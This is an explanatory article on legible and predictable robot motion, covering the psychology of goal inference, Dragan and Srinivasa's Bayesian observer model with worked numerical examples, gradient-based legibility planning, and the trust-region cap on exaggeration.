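# Legible and Predictable Robot Motion: How Actions Signal Intent

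## What people infer from watching a robot move

A robot's motion is legible when an observer who does not know the robot's goal can work it out early, and predictable when an observer who does know the goal sees roughly the movement they expected. The terms belong to human–robot interaction, the branch of robotics that deals with machines working among people. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) gave them their present meaning and argued that the two properties are fundamentally different and often conflict.

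Suppose a robot hand is reaching across a table for the right-hand bottle of two that stand close together. The shortest path is a straight line, but for much of the way it barely differs from the path to the left bottle. A person who plans to pick up whichever bottle the robot leaves has to wait until the hand has nearly arrived. If the hand swings out to the right before coming in, the person can tell much sooner. But someone who already knew the robot's goal would find the swing odd, since the direct path was open.

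The hand's trajectory is the path it follows over time from start to goal. A partial trajectory, or prefix, is the part an observer has seen so far. The two bottles are the candidate goals, which are the goals the observer thinks the robot might be pursuing.

Most robots move without regard to observers. Their motion is functional, meaning that it reaches the goal and avoids collisions, which is enough for a machine packing parts alone in a cell. But functional motion can look very strange. Dragan points out in *Legible Robot Motion Planning* that many planners search for a path by random sampling, so the same robot may take a different route each time it does the same task. Planners that minimise a cost function are more consistent, and their trajectories change only slightly when the target object moves slightly, but they still don't take the observer into account.

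### From action to goal, and from goal to action

The definitions rest on a distinction from psychology. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, separated two inferences that people make when they watch somebody act. The first goes from action to goal. If a friend is busy with the coffee machine, you infer that a cup of coffee will soon appear. The second goes from goal to action. If you know she wants coffee, you expect her to fetch water, heat it and put coffee in a cup. People switch between the two all the time. If you expect her to reach for the instant coffee and she reaches for the tea bags, you change your mind about what she is making.

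Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, defined a property of motion for each inference. Legible motion lets an observer infer the correct goal from the action, quickly and confidently. Speed matters because any successful reach reveals its goal once the hand closes on the bottle, so legibility has to come from the motion before that point. Predictable motion matches the action an observer would infer from the goal.

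Predictable motion is often legible too. If only one bottle stands on the table, a straight reach is what everyone expects, and it also makes the goal clear. Predictability and legibility differ when more than one goal would explain what the observer has seen, which is also when the observer most needs to know the robot's goal.

Handwriting shows the same difference between legibility and predictability. People make some effort to write legibly when someone else has to read the result, and fall back on habit when they write for themselves. Robohub's *Planning robot motions that humans can relate to* (2014) gives the examples of a letter to a friend and a personal diary. A friend who opened the diary would expect the everyday scrawl and be surprised by careful lettering, so the scrawl is predictable even though it is hard to read. The comparison is good except that a reader can study a finished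 page, while someone watching a robot has to judge its intent from the start of the motion.

### Why observers expect efficiency

An observer can't infer a goal from an action, or an action from a goal, on the evidence alone. Somebody pouring water from a bottle into a cup might want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup or measure the water, and an observer can't tell which from the pouring alone. Knowing that a person wants coffee doesn't determine what they will do either, since they could begin by planting a coffee bush. Csibra and Gergely call both inferences inverse problems, in which the available information leaves too many solutions open, so an observer must make further assumptions to solve them.

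The assumption that matters most for robots is the principle of rational action: people expect an agent to reach its goal by an efficient route, given the obstacles in its way. Observers who know the goal can therefore predict that the agent will take the most efficient action toward it. If they don't know the goal but have seen part of the action, they can infer the goal by considering which end state the action would efficiently bring about.

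Evidence for the principle comes from infants. György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues published the best-known experiment in 1995, as *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, and followed it up in 1999. Infants repeatedly watched a computer animation in which a ball approached another ball by jumping over an obstacle between them (described in Csibra, 2003, *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*). The experimenters then removed the obstacle and showed two versions, one in which the ball made the same jump and one in which it went straight across. Infants tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations (reviewed in Baillargeon, Scott and Bian, 2016). If they had merely got used to the jump, they should have looked longer at the straight path, which was new, but nine- and twelve-month-olds looked longer at the jump.

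In a control version, the obstacle stood behind the moving ball from the beginning, so the jump never served any purpose. Infants who had watched this version did not show the same surprise at the later jump, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that babies just dislike pointless jumps.

That experiment concerns the inference from goal to action. Csibra also reports an experiment on the inference from action to goal, in which infants watched an animation of a large ball following a small one. The small ball slipped through a narrow gap, the large ball went around, and both left the screen before any catch. The experimenters then revealed the hidden part of the scene, where the small ball stopped. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when the large ball rolled past it than when it stopped alongside, so they had inferred an end state they had not been shown.

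Looking times are indirect evidence, but infants' own behaviour supports the same conclusion. In a 2002 study by Gergely and colleagues, 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light by touching it with her head. Most later copied her if her hands had been free, but only a minority did if she had been using them to hold a blanket around herself. In the second case the babies had less reason to copy her, because their own hands were free.

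Kamewari and colleagues reported in 2005 that infants of six and a half months attribute goals to a humanoid robot's motion as they do to a human's action. Csibra's *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants* found that they attribute goals to inanimate agents too, contrary to some people's interpretation of the earlier result, that babies this young restrict goals to humans and things that look human. Observers also don't need to credit an agent with a mind to infer its goal. In *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), Csibra and Gergely had argued that infants start by relating actions to outcomes and only later explain them in terms of beliefs and desires. An adult can likewise infer a robot arm's goal without having a view on whether the arm wants anything.

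People also have other ways to interpret actions, but these suit robots less well. They can recall what an action led to before, which does not help with an unfamiliar movement, or imagine what they would be doing if they moved that way, which assumes a body like their own. Expecting the agent to act efficiently requires neither past experience of the movement nor a similar body, but it does require some knowledge of the agent's constraints. Csibra and Gergely warn that observers who lack this knowledge will draw wrong conclusions. This warning is quite relevant to robot arms, whose joint limits most people around them cannot see.

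The relevant efficiency is therefore the one the observer perceives. Dragan and Srinivasa represent it with a cost function, *C*, which assigns lower costs to trajectories the observer expects more. The simplest example is the length of the hand's path. The cost function is the core of the robot's observer model, which describes how an observer infers the robot's goal from its motion and predicts its motion from a known goal.

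### Cues and signals

People who act together also change their own movements to make these inferences easier for each other, which psychologists call sensorimotor communication. Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013), in *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, give the example of a volleyball player who exaggerates a pass to the right, using the same arm movement to play the ball and to show her teammates where it is going.

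In *Kinematics fingerprints of leader and follower role-taking during cooperative joint actions*, Sacheli, Tidoni and colleagues (2013) had pairs of people grasp a bottle-shaped object at the top or bottom, as nearly simultaneously as they could. In one condition, only one partner, the leader, knew which part to grasp. Leaders reaching for the top raised their hand's path well above normal, and leaders reaching for the bottom lowered it.

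Several later experiments suggest that leaders exaggerate their movements to convey specific information, not just to get the partner's attention. *The body talks*, by Pezzulo, Donnarumma and colleagues, reviews them. Vesper and Richardson (2014) gave leaders four possible buttons to press and found that they altered their reach differently for different buttons. Candidi and colleagues (2015) had pairs repeat the grasping task while the leader's targets followed a hidden rule, such as up, down, up. Leaders usually stopped exaggerating once the follower seemed to have picked up the rule. Leibfried and colleagues (2015) found less signalling when it carried a larger penalty and when the partner was less uncertain. If the exaggeration were only a by-product of moving with someone else, it would probably continue after the partner no longer needed it.

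These results support the distinction that Dockendorff, Schmitz and colleagues (2024) draw between cues and signals in *Communicative modulations of early action components support the prediction of distal goals*. A cue is a feature of natural movement that happens to inform an observer, while a signal is one that the actor produces in order to inform. A gazelle's tracks are a cue because they show a lion where it went, although the gazelle did not run in order to leave them. Cues and signals are hard to tell apart in practice, and Pezzulo and colleagues complain in their review that most experiments do not separate them. The best test, used in Candidi's study, is whether the behaviour stops when the partner already has the information.

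In the bottle example, the straight reach offers only cues, and poor ones for most of the movement. The outward swing is a signal, because the planner selected it for its effect on the observer. An exaggerated movement takes more effort and may miss its target, so Pezzulo and colleagues treat signalling as a trade-off, worthwhile only when the partner is uncertain.

When a shared goal is already clear, people tend to make their actions more predictable. Vesper and colleagues (2011) asked pairs to press buttons at the same moment without any feedback from each other. Participants' timing varied less than when they acted alone, and the steadier it was, the better they coordinated.

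Dragan distinguishes inferring a goal from conveying one. Earlier models of intention-reading dealt with inference, in which an observer sees one action and compares the goals that might explain it. Conveying a goal requires comparing actions by how strongly each favours the true goal over its rivals, and the best action by this measure may not be the most probable one for that goal. For example, a straight reach is the most likely way to fetch the right-hand bottle, but it is also a fairly likely start to fetching the left-hand one. Swinging to the right is less likely for either bottle, but far less likely for the left, so it signals the goal more clearly.

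### "Legible" robots before 2013

Roboticists had been using the word "legible" for some years without separating legibility from predictability. Dragan and Srinivasa observe that robotics papers used "predictable" without explanation but usually explained "legible", a word normally used for writing, as meaning that observers could recognise, infer or understand the robot's intentions. Some papers also linked legibility to safety. In *Influence of Legibility on Perceived Safety in a Virtual Human-Robot Path Crossing*, Lichtenthäler, Lorenz and Kirsch started from the view that people will not feel safe around a robot unless its behaviour is legible. They showed participants first-person video of a robot crossing their path under two different navigation algorithms. In 2013 Lichtenthäler and Kirsch defined legible behaviour as behaviour that both expresses intent and meets expectations, which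 combined the two properties.

A robot that moves as expected makes its intentions clear when it has only one plausible goal. Much of this work assumed that this was true in general, and the assumption shaped the methods. Beetz and colleagues (2010) had robots learn from demonstrations, which makes motion more familiar and was therefore supposed to make it more legible. Other groups planned motion that kept the robot visible to the person, but a person who can see the robot's hand may still not know which of two bottles it is reaching for.

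The most direct attempts borrowed from animators, who have to make drawn characters' intentions readable at a glance. The twelve principles associated with the Disney studio include exaggeration and anticipation, which is a preparatory movement that signals the main one. Gielniak and Thomaz, among others, wrote algorithms that added such effects to existing robot motions. Anticipation fits the later definition of legibility well because it moves the informative part of a movement towards its beginning.

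A general rule such as "exaggerate" doesn't specify the direction or the amount. Swinging to the right helps when the other bottle is on the left, but if there is a third bottle further to the right, the same swing would suggest that one. Pezzulo and colleagues found this dependence in a simulation with three possible reaches, where the same reach needed a larger and longer deviation to distinguish it from one alternative than from the other. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore had their planner maximise the probability that an observer infers the correct goal from the candidates on the table. The planner produced exaggerated motion without any animation principle written into it.

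## How an observer's guess about the goal is calculated

A planner that maximises the probability of a correct guess must calculate that probability. The observer model that Dragan and colleagues gave their robot uses the cost function *C* to calculate the probabilities of trajectories, then uses those to calculate the probabilities of goals.

### From costs to probabilities

Path length is the simplest cost function, but Dragan and Srinivasa mostly use half the squared speed of the hand, summed over the whole movement. A straight line minimizes both costs, but the hand must also move at constant speed to minimize the second, while path length doesn't depend on speed.

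For an observer who knows the goal, the model predicts the trajectory with the lowest cost. A real person would hardly be astonished, though, if the hand strayed a centimetre from it. The model therefore gives every trajectory some probability, which falls exponentially as the cost rises:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(−C(trajectory))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp(−C) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −C. Each extra unit of cost divides a trajectory's probability by about 2.7.

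Dragan (2015) derives the exponential from the principle of maximum entropy. Suppose the robot's only information about an observer's expectations is the average trajectory cost they expect. The principle selects the distribution over trajectories that has this average and spreads probability most evenly, which avoids any further assumptions. Each trajectory's probability is then proportional to exp(−λ*C*), where *C* is its cost and λ is a positive constant that grows as the observer expects more efficiency. Dragan then absorbs λ into *C*, which simplifies the notation but makes the results depend on the units of cost.

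Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced the exponential model in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and used it to learn how taxi drivers choose routes. They collected over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh and fitted the costs of turns and road types that best explained the routes. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route matched an average of 79% of the distance driven, compared with 72% for a model in which drivers take the fastest route. So people do travel roughly efficiently, under a cost that a computer can learn. But this is evidence about how people choose their own routes, and planning a robot's motion requires knowing how people expect the robot to move.

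### From a partial trajectory to a goal

An observer who doesn't know the goal has to reason backwards from the prefix. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each candidate goal G:

P(G | prefix) ∝ P(prefix | G) × P(G)

P(G), the prior, is how probable the goal seemed before the robot moved. Dragan assumes equal priors but notes that the task or the robot's previous actions could supply better ones. In one example from Ziebart and colleagues, a taxi heading west is very unlikely to be going to any of three destinations in the east, but its route fits two other destinations about equally well. The choice between those two depends mostly on the prior, which comes from drivers' earlier trips.

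P(prefix | G) is the probability of seeing this prefix if the robot is going to G. To find it, imagine every possible trajectory from the start S to the goal, each with its weight exp(−C). The probability is the share of the total weight that belongs to trajectories beginning with the observed prefix. Costs add up along a trajectory, so the share splits into separate factors, where Q is the hand's current position:

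P(prefix | G) = exp(−C(prefix)) × (total weight of all routes from Q to G) / (total weight of all routes from S to G)

On a road map, a computer can work out these totals exactly. An arm with many joints has too many possible routes for that, so Dragan and Srinivasa replace each total with the weight of the single lowest-cost route, multiplied by a constant. This approximation, known as Laplace's method, is justified because the exponential gives high-cost routes very little weight, so the total depends mainly on the lowest-cost route and its close neighbours. How much the neighbours contribute depends on how sharply the cost rises around the lowest-cost route. For a quadratic cost, such as squared speed, Dragan and Srinivasa treat this contribution as constant, so it drops out of the calculation. For path length, dropping it is a further approximation.

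Let V_G(Q) stand for the lowest cost of getting from Q to G, and V_G(S) for the lowest cost from the start. The formula is then:

P(G | prefix) = exp(−C(prefix) − V_G(Q) + V_G(S)) × P(G) / Z

Z is the sum of the same expression over all the candidate goals, which makes their probabilities add up to one.

The exponent measures how large a detour the robot has made if G is its goal. The detour is the difference between C(prefix) + V_G(Q), the lowest cost of a complete trip to G that begins the way this one did, and V_G(S), the lowest cost of any trip from the start to G. Goals that imply a small detour get a high probability. The calculation assumes that the robot will be perfectly efficient from now on. Subtracting V_G(S) keeps a goal from getting a higher probability merely because it is close. Before the robot moves, the detour is zero for every goal and the probabilities equal the priors.

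### Scoring a whole trajectory

The predictability score is exp(−C) for the complete trajectory. It lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the other candidate goals.

The legibility score is a weighted average of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal over the course of the movement:

Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | prefix up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Dragan and Srinivasa suggest the weight f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement, so the weight declines steadily to zero. Early moments count more because every successful reach reveals its goal by the end. A different f would move the exaggeration earlier or later in the trajectory.

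*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses this score with a weight that emphasises early cues, and *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) uses it with path length as the cost and T − t as the weight.

Anyone implementing the score should be careful to include Z. *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (Jain, Chen and colleagues, 2020) also uses path length, but its printed formula for the goal's probability omits Z. That may be only shorthand. Taken literally, the formula would measure the detour to one goal and ignore the others, so the straight path would always score highest and legibility would become a kind of predictability.

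*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) proposes a different measure for robots that help the person steering them. It divides the likelihood of a single robot action under the intended goal by its likelihood under the most confusable rival goal. The measure uses single actions because scoring a complete trajectory requires planning it in advance, which the robot can't do when it has to respond immediately to the user.

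### A worked example

Put the hand at (0, 0), the right-hand bottle, which is the true goal, at (1, 4), and the other bottle at (−1, 4). The cost is path length and the priors are equal. Both bottles are 4.12 units from the start, so V_G(S) is the same for both and makes no difference. The probability of the true goal then depends only on *d*, the hand's distance from the wrong bottle minus its distance from the right one:

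P(true goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

The table compares three trajectories. Each goes straight to a first waypoint and then straight to the true goal. The legibility scores are for motion at constant speed and use the weight T − t.

| First waypoint | Distance to true goal | Distance to other goal | P(true goal) at waypoint | Total path length | Predictability relative to direct path | Legibility score |
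|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 1), on the direct path | 3.09 | 3.25 | 0.54 | 4.12 | 1 | 0.58 |
| (1, 1) | 3.00 | 3.61 | 0.65 | 4.41 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| (2, 1) | 3.16 | 4.24 | 0.75 | 5.40 | 0.28 | 0.67 |

When the robot is a quarter of the way along the direct path, the modelled observer gives the correct goal a probability only slightly above 50%. Detouring out to (1, 1) raises that probability by 11 percentage points and makes the path 7% longer. Going out to (2, 1) adds another 10 points, but it lengthens the path by a further 22% and sharply reduces predictability.

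The legibility scores are closer together than the probabilities at the waypoint because the probability starts at 0.50 and ends at 0.88 on all three trajectories. Legibility scores were also close for the two reaches that Dragan and Srinivasa designed for an experiment with HERB, a two-armed robot. The more legible reach scored 0.67 for legibility and 0.42 for predictability, and the other scored 0.63 and 0.54.

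A person who sees the hand on the bottle would be certain of the goal, but the calculated probability ends at 0.88 because of the scale factor λ. The bottles are 2 units apart, so *d* can't exceed 2, and with λ = 1 the highest possible probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88. If λ were twice as large, the three probabilities at the waypoint would be 0.58, 0.77 and 0.90, and the final one would be 0.98. The relative predictability of the two detours would fall to 0.56 and 0.08. The ranking of the trajectories doesn't change, but the absolute figures mean little until someone fits λ to real observers' guesses.

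### When the two properties agree

If the bottles are farther apart, at (3, 4) and (−3, 4), the probability of the true goal is already 0.74 a quarter of the way along the direct path. That is about what the widest swing achieved when the bottles were close together. When the goals are well separated, the efficient path to one is inefficient for the others, so predictable motion is also legible. Dragan and Srinivasa find that the closer together the goals are, the further a legible trajectory has to depart from the predictable one.

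When the bottles are close, the likelihoods show the conflict between predictability and legibility. If the direct path's prefix has a likelihood of 1 when the robot is going to the right-hand bottle, it has a likelihood of 0.85 when the robot is going to the left-hand one, so it hardly separates the two goals. The prefix that ends at (2, 1) is much less likely for either goal, at 0.28 for the right-hand bottle and 0.09 for the left-hand one, but it favors the right-hand bottle by three to one. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) describes a legible action as one that is unexpected in general, which prompts the observer to look for a reason, and the true goal is a fairly good one.

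Predictable motion can also be the most legible option without being very legible. Suppose there is a third bottle at (0, 4), between the original two, and the robot wants that one. Swinging to either side would suggest an outer bottle, so going straight is the most legible choice. At (0, 1), the middle bottle's probability is still only 0.34, barely above the initial one in three. In such a scene, the most legible trajectory to the middle goal from Dragan and Srinivasa's planner is also the predictable one. The robot would need some other signal to make its goal clear early, or the person would have to wait.

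### Only the present position counts

The cost of the prefix, C(prefix), appears in the formula for every candidate goal and has the same value each time. Dividing by Z therefore cancels it, which leaves:

P(G | prefix) ∝ exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)) × P(G)

The calculation uses only two points from the route so far, the start and the hand's current position. Suppose the hand first moves left to (−1, 1), where the model gives the true goal a probability of 0.35, and then crosses to (1, 1). The probability there is 0.65, the same as if the hand had gone to (1, 1) directly. A person would probably remember the move to the left and wonder about it.

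C(prefix) had already cancelled out of the formula that Ziebart and colleagues used to infer taxi drivers' destinations, which contains only terms for the routes available from the present position and those available from the start. Dragan and Srinivasa include C(prefix) when they state the probability, but it no longer appears when they derive the equations for the planner.

Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, proved this property as a theorem about inferring where someone is going, and treated it as an advantage. Their example is a surveillance system that tries to work out which boarding gate a person in an airport is heading for. The person may cross the terminal several times to buy a newspaper, get coffee and use the toilet. They showed that the system doesn't need to track these detours, because the entry point and current location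 are enough to rank the gates in the same order as the full path would. A system that only needs a ranking can therefore use much less computation and far fewer cameras.

The plain exponential formula is less attractive as a model of a human observer, because it can keep giving a goal a high probability after the agent stops making progress towards it. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) examines an agent on a grid with three possible goals. The agent sets off efficiently towards one of them, then walks in loops, returning each time to the same square. Under the plain formula, the favoured goal has a probability of 0.98 both when the agent first reaches the square and after ten visits. A popular variant by Ramirez and Geffner does worse, because the probability it gives that goal rises slightly with every loop. When the agent zigzags, the same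 variant gives one goal a probability of 0.98 and, a little later, gives another more than 0.99.

They remedy this by making λ depend on the agent's behaviour so far. For each goal, they divide the lowest possible cost of the trip by the lowest total cost still possible given what the agent has already done, then take the largest of these ratios. This ratio is 1 if the agent has been perfectly efficient for some goal and falls as its behaviour becomes wasteful for all of them. Raising it to a chosen power gives the new λ. With a power of 2, the probability of the looping agent's favoured goal drops from 0.98 on the first visit to 0.58 on the second and 0.34 by the tenth. In the two-bottle example, the probability at (1, 1) is 0.63 if the hand came directly and 0.56 if it went left first. This seems closer to how a person would react, though only an experiment could show whether people lose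 confidence at this rate.

The prefix can also matter if the observer expects different kinds of movement for different goals, which Dragan allows for with a separate cost function for each goal. For example, an observer might expect a robot to move slowly towards a full glass and quickly towards an empty one. The speed of the prefix would then be evidence, and the prefix's cost would no longer cancel. But her standard model uses one cost function for all goals, and she points out that this makes planning easier because the robot's current state contains everything relevant to the goal. Some later work deliberately makes the same simplification. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) describes a method for step-by-step tasks in which the observer needs only the current state and action.

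### No way to conclude "none of these"

Z sums over the candidate goals only, so the probabilities always sum to one over the list the robot's designer supplied. If a third bottle is added at (3, 4), the right-hand bottle's probability with the hand at (2, 1) drops from 0.75 to 0.27, and the new bottle gets 0.64. The direct path, with the hand at (0.25, 1), would now give the right-hand bottle a higher probability, 0.36. If the third bottle is on the table but missing from the robot's list, the robot will make the wide swing and calculate that its motion was clear, while the person watching reaches for the wrong bottle.

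A more basic problem is that the robot may not be pursuing any of the candidate goals. It may have a fault, or may be moving its arm out of the way. The model can't represent these possibilities, even with Masters and Sardina's remedy, because lowering the confidence only spreads the probability more evenly over the same candidates. A person can conclude that neither bottle is the robot's goal, and some of Dragan and Srinivasa's participants leaned toward that conclusion when the exaggeration was extreme.

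The information needed for that conclusion is available before the division by Z. A strange prefix has a high cost, so its likelihood is low for every goal, which ought to make an observer suspicious. Dividing by Z discards this overall low likelihood and keeps only the comparison between goals. Later models can use the discarded information by adding an unknown-model hypothesis to the list, which can become more probable than any candidate goal when they all explain the motion poorly.

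Without such an addition, absurd movements can look very informative. In the original two-bottle example, suppose the hand goes to (10, 1), more than twice as far from the start as either bottle. Reaching the true goal by that route takes 19.5 units instead of 4.1, and the route's predictability relative to the direct path is about two in ten million. Yet the modelled observer is 87% sure that the robot is reaching for the right-hand bottle. A planner that maximises legibility alone would favour such detours, so Dragan and Srinivasa confine it to a trust region, a cap on the trajectory's cost.

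## How a robot plans legible motion, and why exaggeration needs a limit

Scoring a trajectory is much easier than finding a good one, because a hand can reach a bottle in infinitely many ways. The planner in *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) starts from the predictable trajectory, calculates which small change would raise the legibility score fastest, makes that change and repeats, so it doesn't have to search through every possible trajectory.

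### Bending the path

The planner stores a trajectory as a list of waypoints, which are the hand's positions at evenly spaced times. The start and the goal stay fixed. For every waypoint in between, the planner calculates the gradient of the legibility score: the direction in which to move that waypoint to raise the score fastest, and how quickly the score would rise. Dragan gives a simplified formula in her thesis. Apart from a constant factor, the gradient at time t is:

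f(t) × P(true goal) × Σ P(G) × (∇V_G − ∇V_true)

The probabilities are the modelled observer's at time t, and the sum runs over all the candidate goals. V_G is still the lowest cost of getting from the hand's current position to goal G, and ∇V_G points in the direction that raises this cost fastest. Each waypoint therefore moves to where the true goal has a lower cost relative to the other goals. Other goals that the observer finds probable affect this movement more than those it has nearly ruled out, and the weight f(t) pushes early waypoints harder than late ones.

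If the planner moved each waypoint by its own gradient alone, the path would soon have a kink near the start, where the push is strongest but the first position can't move. The update therefore spreads each push along the whole path:

new trajectory = old trajectory + (1/η) × M⁻¹ × gradient

The number η sets the step size, with larger values giving smaller steps. The matrix M comes from the squared-speed cost and links each waypoint to its neighbours. Multiplying by its inverse makes the trajectory behave in a way Dragan compares to an elastic band. If only the middle waypoint is pushed, the waypoints halfway between it and the two ends move half as far in the same direction.

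The update comes from CHOMP, an earlier planner that bends an initial path out of collisions in the same way. When Dragan tested CHOMP on grasping a bottle among clutter, it solved about 80% of the problems and took 0.34 seconds on average. Legibility planning can also be fast if V_G has a simple formula, as it does for squared speed when there are no obstacles. Dragan and Srinivasa report that the planner then runs in real time, even for a robot arm with many joints. With obstacles, the robot usually has to approximate V_G for every candidate goal. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that a crude approximation might be enough, since its errors matter only if they make the motion less legible.

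The two-bottle scene shows where the exaggeration comes from. When cost is based on squared speed, the lowest remaining cost to a goal, V, is the squared distance divided by twice the time left. The gradient formula subtracts ∇V for one bottle from ∇V for the other, so the hand's position cancels, leaving a vector that points from the wrong bottle to the correct one. This vector pushes every waypoint in that direction, so the straight path bows outward from the first step.

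### What changes the shape of the path

The distance between the goals matters most. Suppose the hand is a quarter of the way through its reach and has one unit of time left. With the bottles 2 units apart, as in the earlier example, the observer's probability for the right-hand one is 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)), where x is how far the hand is to the right of its start. On the direct path, x is 0.25 at this point, which gives a probability of 0.62. A probability of 0.9 would require x = 1.1. If the bottles were only 1 unit apart, it would require x = 2.2, but if they were 6 units apart, x = 0.37 would be enough, and the direct path is already at 0.75.

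Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) describe an extreme case in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*. In a corridor with a possible destination at each end, the predictable path is also the most legible one.

If every distance in the two-bottle scene shrinks by half while the timing stays the same, the probability on the direct path drops from 0.62 to 0.53. According to Dragan and Srinivasa, a robot in a small scene could still switch to the other goal with little extra movement, so it has to exaggerate more to make an observer equally confident. The drop assumes that the scale factor λ stays fixed. If people judge a detour relative to the length of the whole trip, a small scene would be as clear to them as a large one.

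A weight f(t) that falls off steeply moves the exaggeration towards the start of the movement. Dragan notes that in the extreme case, the robot signals its goal at the very beginning, a strategy an animator in her research also used.

If the goal is a third bottle midway between the other two, the planner leaves the path straight, because bending it away from one outer bottle would bend it toward the other.

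People expect a robot to keep clear of a wall or a box, so a realistic cost function assigns a high cost to paths near obstacles. But the planner departs from expectations whenever doing so helps the observer tell the goals apart, and in one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples the legible path passes much closer to an obstacle than the predictable one. A robot can't rely on the observer's cost function to keep it safe, so Dragan's planner adds a separate penalty for coming near obstacles.

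The result can also depend on the initial path. The planner makes only small improvements, so it may stop at a local optimum, a path that no small change would improve even though a very different path would score higher. Dragan and Srinivasa found that different initial paths led to different final ones when the cost function included obstacles, and they point out that local optima are possible even when the cost function is squared speed alone. Starting from the predictable trajectory is sensible but doesn't guarantee the best result.

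### Exaggeration without end

In the two-bottle scene, a planner that uses squared speed as the cost never stops exaggerating the path, which is a more serious problem than stopping too early. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that the gradient at every waypoint always points in the direction from the wrong goal to the right one and is nonzero at any finite distance. The steps shrink as the probability the observer assigns to the right goal approaches 1, but each one still moves the path further out.

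At the moment considered above, the observer assigns the right-hand bottle a probability of 0.88 if the hand is at x = 1, 0.98 at x = 2 and more than 0.9999 at x = 5. Each further unit to the right multiplies the odds in favour of that bottle by about 7.4. The cost of the detour so far doesn't limit the exaggeration, because C(prefix) cancels when the model compares the goals. Both bottles have a high cost to reach from far to the right, but the difference between their costs keeps growing, because squaring makes the same extra distance add more cost to a long trip than to a short one.

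Each extra unit of path length, by contrast, adds the same penalty however long the trip is. The gap between the bottles caps the observer's probability at 0.88, as in the earlier example, which limits how much exaggeration can help. But a planner that ignored path length would still accept the absurd detour to (10, 1), because the probability there is 12 percentage points higher than at (2, 1).

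Exaggeration can also keep growing when the optimiser doesn't use gradients. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* uses the same squared-speed cost with STOMP, which tries random variations of a path instead. In a scene where the observer could see only part of the area, the paths became steadily more extreme between the 80th and the 1,000th iteration. The planner always stops after 1,000 iterations, so the amount of exaggeration depends partly on the limit the programmer chose.

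Dragan and Srinivasa argue that exaggeration needs a limit because of the observer model. A person watching might conclude that the robot has broken down or is doing something else, but the model doesn't include those possibilities.

### Capping the cost

Their remedy is the trust region. The planner still maximises legibility, but only among trajectories that satisfy

C(trajectory) ≤ β

where β is the highest cost the designer allows. The name reflects the reasoning behind it: when the motion is still fairly close to what people expect, the model's account of their inferences is probably good enough to trust.

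While the cost is below β, the planner uses the ordinary update. Once the path reaches the cap, the update becomes:

new trajectory = old trajectory + (1/η) × M⁻¹ × (∇Legibility − μ∇C)

Here ∇C is the gradient of the cost, and the planner recalculates the number μ at each step to keep the cost at β. In effect, this removes the part of the step that would raise the cost and corrects any small drift from the cap. The planner keeps reshaping the path until no small change at that cost would make it more legible.

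Other planners subtract a penalty for inefficiency from the legibility score. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) compares ten scoring functions for legible motion, several of which include a separate term for the hand's speed. For a robot in a hallway, Goyal and colleagues use a weighted sum of two costs, one for safety and efficiency and one for legibility. Any positive weight on squared speed prevents endless exaggeration, because the legibility score can't exceed 1 while the cost can grow without limit.

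If the planner penalizes strange motion, the designer has to decide how much added strangeness a given gain in legibility justifies, and the amount of exaggeration then varies from scene to scene. The designer can instead cap how strange the motion may become. A cap fits the problem better if people stop trusting their inferences beyond some level of strangeness, but it also lets the planner make the motion as strange as the cap allows for a tiny gain in legibility, even in a scene that was already clear.

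In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) avoid that waste by first checking whether exaggeration is needed. Their system draws an ellipse around the region between the robot and its goal. If another candidate goal lies inside the ellipse, the robot exaggerates its motion. Otherwise it takes the efficient path. They compared the system with their own reconstruction of an earlier method that always exaggerates. On reaching tasks with no confusable goal nearby, their system scored 0.80 for efficiency and the earlier method scored 0.31, on a scale from 0 for the least efficient path in the training data to 1 for the most efficient. These tests were simulations without human observers, so they don't show whether the ellipse matches what people find confusing. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion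 with Diffusion Models* instead lets the user choose how clearly the robot signals its goal, from ambiguous through predictable to highly legible.

### Where exaggeration stops helping

To test the trust region on people, Dragan and Srinivasa made seven videos of a simulated point robot, a dot moving towards one of two goals. One video showed the predictable trajectory, and the other six showed trajectories their planner produced with β set to 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. Each video lasted 28 seconds, long enough that differences in people's reaction times would matter little.

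The researchers recruited 320 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They analysed 297 responses after removing incomplete ones and those from people who failed an attention check. Each person watched one video, stopped it as soon as they felt confident they knew the robot's goal, and named that goal. Wrong answers scored zero, and correct answers scored higher the earlier they came.

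The size of the trust region significantly affected the scores (F(6, 290) = 12.57, p < 0.001) and accounted for about a fifth of their variation. Every trajectory with β of 20 or more scored significantly higher than the predictable one, and the average score was highest at 40. Dragan and Srinivasa had predicted that legibility would fall significantly once β became large enough, but on this measure it did not, even at 320. Taken alone, this result suggests that exaggeration helps up to a point, and that going further brings no added benefit but no apparent harm.

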